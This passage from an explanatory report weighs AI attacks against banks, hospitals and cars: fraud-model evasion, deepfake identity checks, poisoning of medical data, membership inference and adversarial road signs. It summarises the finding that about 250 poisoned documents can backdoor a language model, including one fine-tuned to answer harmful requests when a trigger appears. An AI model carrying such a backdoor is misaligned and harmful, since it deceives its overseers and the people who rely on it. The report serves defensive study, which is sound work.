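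The loan model was also weak before the attack. Zeng and colleagues scored their models by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a model ranks every bad case above every good one and roughly equal to the share of bad cases if it ranks them at random. About 20% of the loans were bad, so random ranking would score about 0.20, and the model scored only 0.308. A model that separates good and bad loans this poorly probably has many borderline cases, where small changes can reverse the decision.

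In other ways the test was too easy for the models. The attack could move each numerical column by at most a tenth of its standard deviation, whereas a real thief can halve the amount of a payment. This limit also seems too small for the attack to switch a payment from one category to another, because the repair step would restore the original category each time. A real thief can easily change what he buys. Zeng and colleagues describe the limit as a stress test and suggest that future work measure changes by what they cost the attacker.

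The largest gap is that the constraint-aware attack needs gradients, so it doesn't work on the large collections of decision trees that banks commonly use to detect fraud. Zeng and colleagues attacked tree models through queries, but they either left the attack unrestricted or discarded invalid records afterwards. On IEEE-CIS, the neural network held up best of three models against the unrestricted attack and the tree model worst. When the researchers discarded invalid records, the order reversed. A bank that relied on only one of these tests might therefore choose the wrong model, and the benchmark doesn't establish how tree models would fare against an attacker who keeps his records valid.

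Zeng and colleagues also tested defences on the neural network, using the attack with frozen columns. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Not attacked | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, extreme values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

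Adversarial training helped on all three datasets, most of all on the loans. Clipping, which pulls unusually high or low values back towards the normal range, had no effect on the loan model and made the other two worse, probably because the attack makes small changes that leave few extreme values to clip. Zeng and colleagues also averaged the predictions of three different models. This gave the best score on the 2013 card payments, but that test set contained only about ten frauds. On the other datasets, the averaged model scored between 0.03 and 0.11 under attack.

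Banks can also make it harder for thieves to learn from refusals. The MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques recommends limiting the number of queries and giving less detailed answers. A bank can't hide that it refused a payment, but it doesn't have to say why. Limiting attempts per card does little against someone with a hundred cards, so the bank also has to recognise when attempts on different cards come from the same device or go to the same merchant.

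Banks are better protected when attackers have to get past other checks as well as the model. In the phishing case described earlier, the altered logos fooled one component of the detector, but according to MITRE ATLAS the other components still flagged the pages.

### Deepfake video in place of the camera

A thief who can't change a customer's history can instead open a new account in someone else's name. Banks have to verify who their customers are ("know your customer", or KYC), and many now do so remotely. The applicant photographs an identity document and records a short video of their face. Software compares the face with the document, and a liveness check tests whether a real person is in front of the camera.

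The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) describes how criminals get past these checks. They first obtain a stolen or forged identity document. They then use face-swapping software to produce a video of the person pictured on the document blinking and turning their head. A second program replaces the phone's camera feed with this video, so the bank's app receives it as if it were live. Criminals who want many accounts also disguise their devices and internet connections so that the bank doesn't link the applications.

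In November 2025, MITRE ATLAS added a case of this kind, based on a test dated 2024. A red team (people employed to attack systems to find weaknesses) at the identity-verification company iProov used a face-swapped video to get past the liveness check in a mobile app. MITRE ATLAS lists the technique as effective against both passive checks, which only observe the user, and active checks, which ask the user to move.

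iProov (2025) adds that the team collected pictures of its victims online and that the camera-replacement app worked on ordinary Android phones. This is important because half of the eight camera-replacement tools that the World Economic Forum examined needed a phone with its built-in protections removed, which a banking app can often detect.

iProov's test shows that the attack can work, but it is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that the bypass took place in a test environment, and iProov's announcement includes no success rate. iProov also sells identity checks, so it benefits when banks worry about the ones they have. It calls the publication of the MITRE ATLAS entry independent validation, but the entry names iProov's own team as the attacker and cites no outside source.

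Older academic research, independent of vendors, reached a similar conclusion. *Seeing is Living?*, a 2022 study, found that most of the commercial liveness services it examined were vulnerable to deepfakes, including some with defences designed to stop them.

Criminals can also buy the tools to get past face recognition. *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK* (Wang, 2023) lists black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photos, $300 for software with video lessons and $250 for a prepared phone. After the initial $550 for the software and phone, each identity would cost only $5. The paper also mentions two men who got past a local bank's face recognition in 2019 and opened 76 fake accounts. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* describes a live face-swapping tool, on sale in April 2026, whose makers target identity checks at banks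 and cryptocurrency platforms.

Many of these tools may not work well. The World Economic Forum looked at 17 face-swapping tools, relying on their documentation and websites rather than testing them. Five could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could also send the result to an app as a camera feed. The eight camera-replacement tools, which ranged from free to about $3,000, mostly reacted too slowly to random instructions such as "blink now", and they generally failed against modern verification software that checks itself for tampering. But the researchers collected the tools between July 2024 and April 2025, and today's versions are probably better.

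The World Economic Forum also repeats growth figures from two companies that sell protection against attacks that replace the camera feed. iProov reported a 783% increase in these attacks in 2024, and Jumio reported an 88% rise in 2025. Without the starting numbers, it is hard to judge from these percentages how much danger any one bank faces.

Sources disagree about active liveness checks, which ask the user to make certain movements. iProov argues that these checks are particularly vulnerable because deepfakes can now imitate the movements. The World Economic Forum recommends active checks with random prompts, because face-swapping software tends to lag behind them. Both could be right, since attackers can easily prepare for an app that always asks for the same two movements. Random prompts with strict timing are harder to prepare for, at least until the software gets faster.

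### The Shanghai tax fraud

The most expensive case in these records happened outside banking and began before the current generation of deepfake tools. According to MITRE ATLAS, two people in China started using a camera-replacement attack in 2018 to get past a Shanghai tax office's face recognition. They set up a shell company, issued invoices to supposed clients through the tax system, and collected $77 million. MITRE ATLAS cites only one newspaper article for this. Fake invoices can also total much more than their issuers earn, so the figure is a safer measure of the fraud's scale than of its profit.

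The value of a false identity depends on what it lets the criminal do. Getting past the same kind of check might earn a criminal very little at a bank where new accounts start empty and can't borrow, but a great deal in a system that issues tax invoices. So it makes sense for a bank to spend more on checking customers who apply for loans or want to move large sums. Limiting what new accounts can do in their first weeks also reduces the loss from each fake account, even if the bank never improves its liveness check.

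### Is deepfake fraud an attack on AI?

All this can reasonably be seen as ordinary identity fraud. Criminals have long opened accounts with other people's identity documents, and here AI is mainly a tool for doing so. Replacing a phone's camera feed is an attack on the phone's software. The model that compares faces may even work correctly, because the face in the video does match the one on the document.

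The liveness check, however, does fail. It is meant to distinguish a live person from a recording or a synthetic video, and the criminal designs an input that it misclassifies. This fits the definition of evasion, so AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, files the Shanghai fraud under "Adversarial Example".

An attack on an AI system is one that targets a model, whether or not the criminal uses AI. The OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government employees in Wenzhou who used printed masks of their colleagues' faces to fool a face-recognition model and clock in for absent staff. A criminal who uses a deepfake voice to persuade an accountant to transfer money, however, deceives a person and doesn't attack a model.

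The objection is more convincing as advice on what to buy. A bank that thinks of deepfake fraud purely as an AI problem may pay for a better deepfake detector when it would be cheaper to confirm that the video comes from a real camera. Checking the camera is the first measure the World Economic Forum recommends to companies that sell identity checks, and it is conventional software security. The bank should also count each loss only once. If its fraud department already records fake accounts as identity fraud, adding them to a separate total for attacks on AI would overstate the problem.

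### Copying, poisoning and privacy attacks

Most banks can give model extraction a lower priority. A rival that copied a lender's credit model could see how the lender judges risk and offer the lender's best customers a lower rate. But to copy the model from outside, the rival would usually have to submit a thousand or more loan applications, and it would often learn only whether each one was approved. It might also lack some of the records the model used, such as the applicant's history with the bank. An established rival could probably learn more from its own customers' repayments.

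Model extraction ranks higher for a company that sells credit scores to other lenders, because the model is its product. Its clients submit thousands of complete records and receive a precise score for each, which is close to ideal for copying the model.

Extraction also matters more when the copy helps attackers evade the original model. MITRE ATLAS describes researchers who copied a commercial email filter, studied what the copy scored favorably, and used this to write malicious emails that got past the real filter. A fraud gang could do the same with a payment model if it collected enough of the model's answers. Limits on the number of attempts, which slow evasion, would also make this harder.

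Criminals can poison a fraud model because of how banks label payments. A bank often learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains, perhaps weeks later, and it treats undisputed payments as honest. To teach the model that a certain kind of fraud is harmless, a criminal would have to make many similar payments from accounts he controls, so that nobody disputes them. He would then have to wait for the bank to retrain its model, whereas evasion pays him the same day. Even after retraining, his few hundred examples might have no effect among millions.

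Poisoning deserves more attention when a model learns from few examples, as with a new product, or when several banks train on shared records, because one bank's bad labels can affect them all. An employee who labels suspicious payments could also do more damage than an outsider.

Fraud can also corrupt a model's training data without any plan to poison the model. If a customer overlooks a small fraudulent payment, the bank records it as legitimate and trains the next model on it. Successful evasion can therefore make later evasion easier. A bank can limit this by having staff investigate a random sample of approved payments before using them for training.

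Privacy attacks are usually the least important threat to a fraud model. Outsiders see only whether a payment went through, so they have little information to use. If the bank trained the model on all its card customers, a successful membership inference would reveal only that someone has a card with that bank. A criminal can learn this more easily from a stolen letter, and would probably do better to deceive the bank's staff for account details.

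The danger is greater when being in the training data reveals something sensitive about a person. A bank might train a model only on customers who defaulted, or on people it suspected of money laundering. Correctly guessing that someone is in the data could then damage an innocent person's reputation or warn a guilty one. If the bank shares the model's parameters with other institutions, each of them can run white-box attacks on it.

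## Hospitals: poisoned data, patient privacy and ransomware

Few outsiders can send anything to a hospital's AI, so evasion is usually a smaller problem for hospitals than for banks. Researchers disagree about which other threat hospitals should address first. Some say data poisoning, because so many employees add to the records that medical models learn from. Others focus on the criminals who already break into hospitals, and expect them to reach AI by the same routes.

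### The case for poisoning

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical model, regardless of the dataset's size. In its opening example, an employee adds about 250 altered images to a radiology dataset of a million. The model then misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients, and nobody finds out for years.

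If they are right, pooling scans with other hospitals does not make a hospital safer. The attacker still needs only a few hundred images, and more people can add them. Radiology technicians, pathology staff, research coordinators and the people who maintain health records all contribute data as part of their normal work, so they could poison it without breaking into anything or touching the model's code.

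The damage would also be hard to recognise as an attack. If a poisoned model missed more tumours in one group of patients, staff who know about unequal care in medicine would probably blame ordinary bias and investigate no further. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would often need 6 to 12 months to notice the poisoning. They expect longer delays in federated learning, where several hospitals train one model together without sharing their records.

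They worked through eight scenarios:

| Target | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Confidence in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector | Insider with access to the image archive | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model that advises doctors | Insider who rates its answers | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
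| Pathology model that several hospitals train | One compromised hospital | Over a year | Medium |
| Software that writes up patient visits | Hundreds of fake patients | Over a year, or never | Low |
| Organ allocation | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Triage in a crisis | Insider with access to past crisis records | Over a year | Low |
| A vendor's general medical model | A state, a competitor or a vendor's employee | Over a year | Medium |

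The attack on a vendor could do the most damage, since 50 to 200 institutions might install the same backdoor.

Abtahi and colleagues call these scenarios projections, and the detection times are their own judgement. They reserve high confidence for scenarios that healthcare studies directly support, and none of the eight qualifies. The fake-patient scenario is the least plausible. An attacker would pay 200 to 500 people $100 to $400 each, or $20,000 to $200,000 in total, to visit clinics with scripted histories. The attacker would then have to keep hundreds of recruits quiet for more than a year and hope that the health system trained a model on their visits.

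### The case for ransomware

Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. Hospitals suffer so much from it, according to *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026), because they can't go without their systems for long, which puts them under pressure to pay, and because they often can't take clinical equipment out of service to fix known flaws. The paper cites a 2024 intrusion at Change Healthcare, a US company that processes medical payments, which affected 192.7 million people and cost $2.4 billion. Nobody has documented a comparable loss from data poisoning in clinical AI.

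The researchers used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attack techniques, which is the older counterpart of its ATLAS catalogue for AI. They selected 44 attackers with a documented interest in healthcare: 25 groups, 14 malware families and 5 campaigns. They then matched each attacker to the techniques it had used, which produced 1,214 records covering 333 techniques from 2017 to 2024.

They then sorted the techniques into three tiers to tell hospitals what to detect first:

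- Tier 1 has 42 techniques. At least ten attackers use each one, or at least six do and MITRE lists no more than two kinds of data that would reveal it. A link to a software flaw that ransomware gangs exploit also qualifies a technique.
- Tier 2 has 103 techniques, each with three to nine attackers.
- Tier 3 has the remaining 188.

Tier 1 is mostly familiar to security staff. It includes malicious email attachments, flaws in internet-facing systems, and logging in with a real employee's account, which 12 of the 44 attackers have done.

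Rahi and colleagues argue that these techniques also work against clinical AI. Someone with a stolen password for the system that trains a hospital's models could alter the data, copy the weights or replace the finished model. A hospital that detects stolen accounts therefore protects its AI as well as its other systems. The researchers see no need for a separate AI detection programme for Tier 1, but they still recommend controls to protect the integrity of models and data.

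### Where the fixed number comes from

The claim that dataset size doesn't matter rests largely on *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random word fragments. A model that learned from these documents would write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

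Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens (words or parts of words), where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to the *i*th token after reading the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in every size of model, while 100 documents were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If success depended on that share, the largest model should have been much harder to poison.

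Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In another test, they fine-tuned a model to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

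This is good evidence for simple backdoors in language models, but Souly and colleagues note that more complicated behaviour might need more than 250 examples. They also didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened.

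In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Even a small amount produced models that could endanger patients. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that the corrupted models could still do well on common benchmarks, so a hospital can't rule out poisoning by looking at a vendor's test scores.

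Alber and colleagues studied misinformation rather than hidden triggers, so their result doesn't confirm the fixed number. It does suggest which subjects may be easiest to corrupt. The dataset they used had many mentions of depression, strokes and blood pressure but few of individual medicines, so there would be less correct text to offset false claims about those medicines.

### Does the number apply to scans?

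Neither study used images. Abtahi and colleagues say that image classifiers need about 200 to 400 poisoned samples whether they train on 10,000 images or a million, citing BadNets, the patch experiment described earlier. They reason that a model usually goes through its training data three to five times, so 250 poisoned images give it 750 to 1,250 chances to learn the backdoor. This is plausible, but their imaging evidence comes mostly from standard collections of everyday pictures, with only some medical datasets.

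Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, poisoned a medical image classifier by altering pictures of skin lesions with Nightshade, a tool that makes images misleading to models that train on them. The classifier's performance fell, but they don't report how many images they poisoned, so their experiment can't confirm or refute the fixed number.

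A bigger problem is the choice of trigger. Souly and colleagues used a trigger that the attacker adds to the text, so the clean data contains little or nothing that contradicts the poisoned examples. In the pneumonia scenario of Abtahi and colleagues, the trigger is the patient's demographic group. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with later scans, but the clean data contains many correctly labelled scans from the same group, which contradict the poisoned ones.

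Suppose one patient in 20 belongs to the group, and one in 50 patients in the group has pneumonia. A dataset of a million scans would contain about 1,000 correctly labelled pneumonia cases from the group and 250 poisoned ones. A dataset of ten million would contain about 10,000 correct cases and the same 250 poisoned ones. More clean data should therefore weaken this attack, even if it doesn't weaken attacks with a rare trigger. The attacker could choose a rarer trigger, such as a small mark on the image, but he would then also need access to the scans of the patients he wants to harm.

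A technician who adds a scan to the training data may also be unable to change its label if the label comes from the radiologist's report. He would then need a clean-label attack, which would probably require more poisoned images.

The fixed number matters less for a hospital that trains a model on 10,000 of its own images, because 250 poisoned images would be 2.5% of the data. That would be worrying even if an attack's success depended only on the share of poisoned data. The experiments by Souly and colleagues matter most for companies that train on huge collections, because these companies can no longer assume that size protects them.

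### What the intrusion record leaves out

Rahi and colleagues use evidence from real attackers, but each of their 1,214 records links an attacker to a technique without counting attacks. A technique that a gang used once therefore gets the same weight as one it used a thousand times. The records also include every technique on file for each attacker, some of which the attacker may have used only against other industries.

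The dates are even less reliable. Rahi and colleagues dated each technique by when MITRE created the entry for the earliest attacker linked to it. By this measure, techniques for getting into a network fell from 9.0% of the total to zero, even though outsiders must get into a hospital's network before they can attack it. The researchers accept that gaps in documentation could explain the fall. Some of their counts also conflict. For example, the number of attackers who used one Windows tool is 11 in the text and 17 in the table. Either number would put the tool in Tier 1, so such errors hardly affect the priorities.

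The link to AI is the weakest part. MITRE has published only 33 connections between ATT&CK and its AI catalogue, and Rahi and colleagues inferred the rest from broad similarities. Even the published connections are weak evidence on their own. For example, obtaining software tools, a Tier 1 technique, is linked to planting a backdoor in a model that hospitals download. Attackers commonly obtain hacking tools, but that is not evidence that any of them has ever tampered with a medical model.

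Past attacks show who targets hospitals and what they can already do. An intruder who can write to a hospital's training data can probably also encrypt it, which is a much quicker way to get paid. Abtahi and colleagues suggest several motives for poisoning, including sabotage, hatred of a particular group and a rival's commercial advantage. Some people may act on these motives, but probably far fewer than want a ransom.

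Hospitals might not notice poisoning, so the lack of known cases doesn't show that it isn't happening. But ordinary intruders can also stay hidden for a long time. Rahi and colleagues found an average duration of 517 days across five campaigns. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a long delay before detection isn't a reason to rank poisoning above other intrusions.

### What medical models reveal about patients

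An attacker who learns that a patient's record was in the training data doesn't necessarily learn what the record contains, but can infer the patient's diagnosis if everyone in the data has the same disease.

*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about health records. The study compared the model's loss on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data with its loss on 10,000 pairs it hadn't seen. As expected, the average loss was lower for the training pairs (1.96 versus 2.22), but the two groups overlapped heavily. Given one pair from each group, an attacker who picked the one with the lower loss as the training pair would be right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

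An attacker might care only about the cases where the test is most certain. When Nemecek and colleagues set the test to wrongly flag 1% of the unseen pairs, it correctly flagged 1.46% of the training pairs. With 10,000 pairs of each kind, that would be 146 correct flags and 100 false ones. If only one candidate in 100 had been in the training data, about 98% of the flags would be wrong. An attacker with many questions about the same patient could combine the results and might do better.

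An attacker wouldn't need the exact wording of the training data. When Nemecek and colleagues had ChatGPT rephrase the questions and answers, the attack worked about as well as it did with the original wording.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, looked for more serious leaks. They tested EHRMamba2, which reads a patient's history as a series of medical codes and predicts what comes next. They gave it part of a real patient's record, with any codes directly related to a sensitive condition removed, and had it continue the record many times. If the condition appeared in more than 30% of the continuations, they flagged the patient.

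| Type of condition | Patients who had it | Flags from age alone | Flags from 50 codes | Correct flags, 50 codes | Affected patients found, 50 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 4.7% | 0 | 23 | 41% | 1.8% |
| Substance abuse | 6.7% | 0 | 162 | 58% | 8.4% |
| Mental health | 6.0% | 0 | 202 | 72% | 11.4% |

An attacker who knows only a patient's age learns nothing useful from this model. With 50 codes from the patient's record, the attacker's guesses become much better than chance, but an attacker who has those codes has already breached the patient's privacy.

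Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the model memorized a patient's record. In one case, it predicted HIV from a laboratory result common in people with HIV, as a good doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose record mentioned little more than some falls and a short hospital visit. Tonekaboni and colleagues considered that case more suspicious because so little in the record supported the prediction.

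One test of whether the model had memorised a patient or was using medical reasoning was to change the patient's age and run it again. If it had memorised one person, a small change should make the prediction disappear. In the two published examples, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. A hospital could also test the model on patients whose records were not in its training data. If it predicts their conditions just as well, it is using general patterns rather than memorised records.

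Tonekaboni and colleagues also tried membership inference and found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and others. Their study and the one by Nemecek and colleagues both used models trained on MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of de-identified records. These reassuring results may not apply to a model trained on a few hundred patients with a rare disease. Eniolade (2026) warns in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* that models trained on small groups of patients often memorise more.

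For most hospitals, exposure of the patient records themselves is the larger privacy risk. An intruder who copies a patient database gets names and diagnoses without having to guess. Staff can also leak records by accident. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* gives the example of pasting patient information into consumer chatbots that the hospital doesn't control. Giving staff an approved tool with a suitable contract probably prevents more exposure than training a diagnostic model with differential privacy.

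### Privacy law and device rules

Health-privacy law makes hospitals pay for some of the harm a leak does to patients. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts the use of identifiable records and requires hospitals to notify patients of a breach. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Patients may also sue. Tonekaboni and colleagues mention a $20 million lawsuit against Stanford Hospital over leaked records.

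These costs belong in a hospital's estimate of its annual loss, but mainly under stolen databases and misdirected records. It is much less clear how the law would treat a model that lets an attacker guess slightly better than chance, especially if the hospital removed names and other identifying details before training.

The same privacy laws can make poisoning harder to find. Catching a group of fake patients who tell the same story requires comparing visits across many people. Abtahi and colleagues report that HIPAA allows some such analysis, but that most institutions avoid large searches through identifiable records for fear of breaking the rules. In federated learning, a hospital usually can't inspect its partners' records at all.

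Their account of European law is inconsistent. They write that the GDPR requires explicit consent for such analysis, but later that it permits processing for legitimate security purposes. They conclude that the obstacles are practical and that a hospital can overcome them by documenting its purpose and setting up formal monitoring. The hospital can also make some checks without reading anyone's medical history, such as looking for an employee who suddenly uploads far more scans than usual.

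The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much diagnostic AI as a medical device. According to Abtahi and colleagues, the agency expects makers to monitor a product's performance throughout its life. A maker that wants to update its model after approval can submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the intended changes and how it will test them. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws and a list of the devices' software components.

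Abtahi and colleagues reviewed these rules as they stood in late 2025. They found that the FDA's approach to AI concentrated on drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients and equipment change, and they want the agency to require tests against deliberate attacks. The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 did list data poisoning as a threat to AI devices, but FDA clearance doesn't prove that anyone has looked for a backdoor. A hospital can ask the maker where the training data came from, who could change it, and how the model performs for different groups of patients.

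### Where a hospital should start

Most hospitals should spend first on stopping ordinary intruders. Ransomware can close a whole hospital and gives attackers a clear way to profit, and the defences against intruders also protect training data and model weights. For 12 of the Tier 1 techniques, Rahi and colleagues found published detection rules that a hospital can use straight away. They call these rules zero-cost, but a hospital still has to pay staff to install them and answer the alerts.

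How much a hospital should spend on defending against poisoning depends on whether it trains models. If it buys a finished model and sends no data back, its technicians can't poison the model, and the remaining risk lies with the supplier. If it trains or fine-tunes models on its own records, defences against outsiders won't stop an employee who misuses legitimate access. The hospital then needs to record who added or changed each training example and keep a separate set of test cases that few people can edit.

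Abtahi and colleagues also propose running several different models and looking for disagreements between them, including disagreements between a model and its earlier versions. They haven't tested this in a hospital or measured its cost. Expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases, so if the models disagreed as often, a hospital with 100,000 scans a year would have 3,000 to 5,000 cases to review. Abtahi and colleagues therefore suggest watching for unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in disagreements about one group of patients.

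Testing for other attacks may be getting cheaper. Eniolade had AI agents follow a written specification to test small clinical models for evasion and membership inference. Two of the three agents completed all 18 of their runs, for $8 and $12 in total. The tests don't look for poisoning. The scoring method is Eniolade's own and has not had independent peer review.

A hospital can find some poisoning by counting missed diagnoses separately for each group of patients. Suppose a model normally misses 10% of cancers, but a backdoor makes it miss 60% in a group with two cancers a month. Over six months, the hospital would expect about seven missed cancers in that group instead of one. Six extra misses could easily pass for chance in the figures for all patients. Some of the missed patients may not return until their disease has advanced, so the hospital also needs doctors to recheck a random sample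 of the scans the model marked clear.

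## Vehicles, power grids and military sensors: false inputs

When a model's output controls a machine, even a very rare attack can deserve a high rank, because a single success may kill people or wreck expensive equipment. A car that misses a stop sign reaches the junction seconds later, which leaves much less time to catch the error than doctors have to recheck a scan that a poisoned model marked clear.

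Suppose a chemical plant would lose $100 million if someone tricked its control system into releasing toxic gas. If this happened once every 50 years, the expected annual loss would be $2 million, about the same as 6,700 card frauds of $300 each. If it happened once every 5,000 years, the expected annual loss would be $20,000. Nobody has the data to choose between these rates, so the ranking has to be based mainly on the size of the loss and how easily an attacker could cause it.

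The time available to step in matters too. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: How Frontier AI Reshapes System-Level Security Risk Dynamics in Critical Infrastructure*, argue that operators of power grids, water systems and similar services should measure how long it takes to contain an unsafe event, including the time staff spend checking the alarm and getting approval. People can prevent the harm only if

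time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until harm

At 25 mph, a car travels 50 metres in about 4.5 seconds, while a water tank may take hours to overflow, long enough for someone to go and check it. The car therefore needs protection that works without a person, even if their AI models are equally easy to fool.

### How an altered road sign misleads a car

Many new cars have a traffic-sign detector, a model that searches each camera image for signs. For each possible sign, it outputs a location, a type and a confidence score. The car's software ignores any detection that scores below a set threshold. To hide a stop sign from the detector, an attacker designs a sticker whose pattern pushes the score below that threshold, though a human driver can still recognize the sign.

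The sticker has to work from many distances and angles and in different light. The attacker therefore simulates many views of the sign and searches for the pattern *δ* that gives the lowest average score:

minimise the average, over all views *v*, of score(*v*(*x* + *δ*))

Here *x* is the sign, *v* turns it into the camera's view from one position, and the score is the detector's confidence that it is a stop sign. The pattern also has to fit on the sticker and use printable colours.

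An attacker can also put up a poster that the detector mistakes for a sign. But someone who wants to cause a crash can just steal the stop sign, which fools human drivers as well.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether such attacks work more widely, using four borrowed or rented car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling US brands.

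The researchers recreated three published attacks that had already hidden signs from detectors other than the ones used to design them. The cars' software is secret, so they designed their stickers using two public detectors. On the roof of an empty car park, they drove each car at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

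With three attacks and two public detectors, there were six stickers for each type of sign. The researchers tested each one three times.

| Car | Sign | Stickers tested | Stickers that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 6 | 0 |
| C2 | Stop | 6 | 2 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C3 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 6 | 0 |

The two successful stickers worked in all three runs and the others failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tried their attacks on unfamiliar detectors. Under the original papers' conditions, the recreated attacks succeeded between 60.5% and 98.7% of the time, close to the published rates or better, so poor copies of the attacks don't explain the gap.

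An attacker who owned a C2 could try stickers in private until one worked, then use it against other C2s. The danger to C2 owners is therefore much greater than the 6.67% average suggests, while owners of the other three models have little to fear from these particular stickers.

### Why the stickers failed

Wang and colleagues suggest that one reason is that cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still reacted as if the sign were there. A sticker has to hide the sign from such a car at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If an attack has the same chance *p* of working at each of *n* independent moments, then

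chance of hiding a real sign = *p*ⁿ

chance of making a fake sign appear = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, an attack has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign and a 97% chance of faking one. The true gap is probably smaller, because the moments aren't independent. A sticker that works at 20 metres is likely to work at 19. When Wang and colleagues took the system's memory into account, some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker knew everything about the detector.

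However, memory can't fully explain the road test results. The stickers fooled only one car, which does remember signs, and every sticker failed on the only car without this memory. The detectors in the cars may differ too much from the public ones.

The tests also covered only attempts to hide signs from the cars, although Wang and colleagues' own analysis suggests that fake signs would work better. The tests measured what the car displayed, not whether it braked. A missing icon on the dashboard may do no harm if the driver is attentive. A driverless taxi has nobody to notice the real sign, so it needs another source of information, such as a map of known junctions.

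The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is too generous because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, while the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands.

### What vehicle security rules require

In the European Union and other places that apply UN Regulation No. 155, manufacturers need a certified system for managing cyber risk before they can get a new type of vehicle approved. They have to assess the risks to that type, protect against them and test the protection. Once the vehicles are on the road, manufacturers must watch for attacks and report to the authorities at least once a year. The EU has applied the regulation to new types since July 2022 and to new vehicles generally since July 2024.

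The regulation sets no pass mark for resisting altered signs. Its list of threats concentrates on communications, software updates and manufacturers' servers, so whether anyone tests a vehicle with altered signs depends largely on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. The United States doesn't apply the regulation. Its road-safety agency publishes voluntary cybersecurity advice, but it can order a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. A fleet buyer can't assume that anyone has tested an approved vehicle's cameras against deliberate deception.

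### False readings in power, water and factories

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies from seven countries, including the US. The guidance sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment, which also gives a rough idea of what false data could do.

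| Where the AI runs | Example of its use | Likely effect of false data |
|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | Balancing loads, spotting abnormal readings | A machine does the wrong thing at once |
| Supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of a fault | Staff miss a fault or chase a false alarm |
| Supervision of a whole site | Predicting when equipment needs maintenance | Repairs happen too early or too late |
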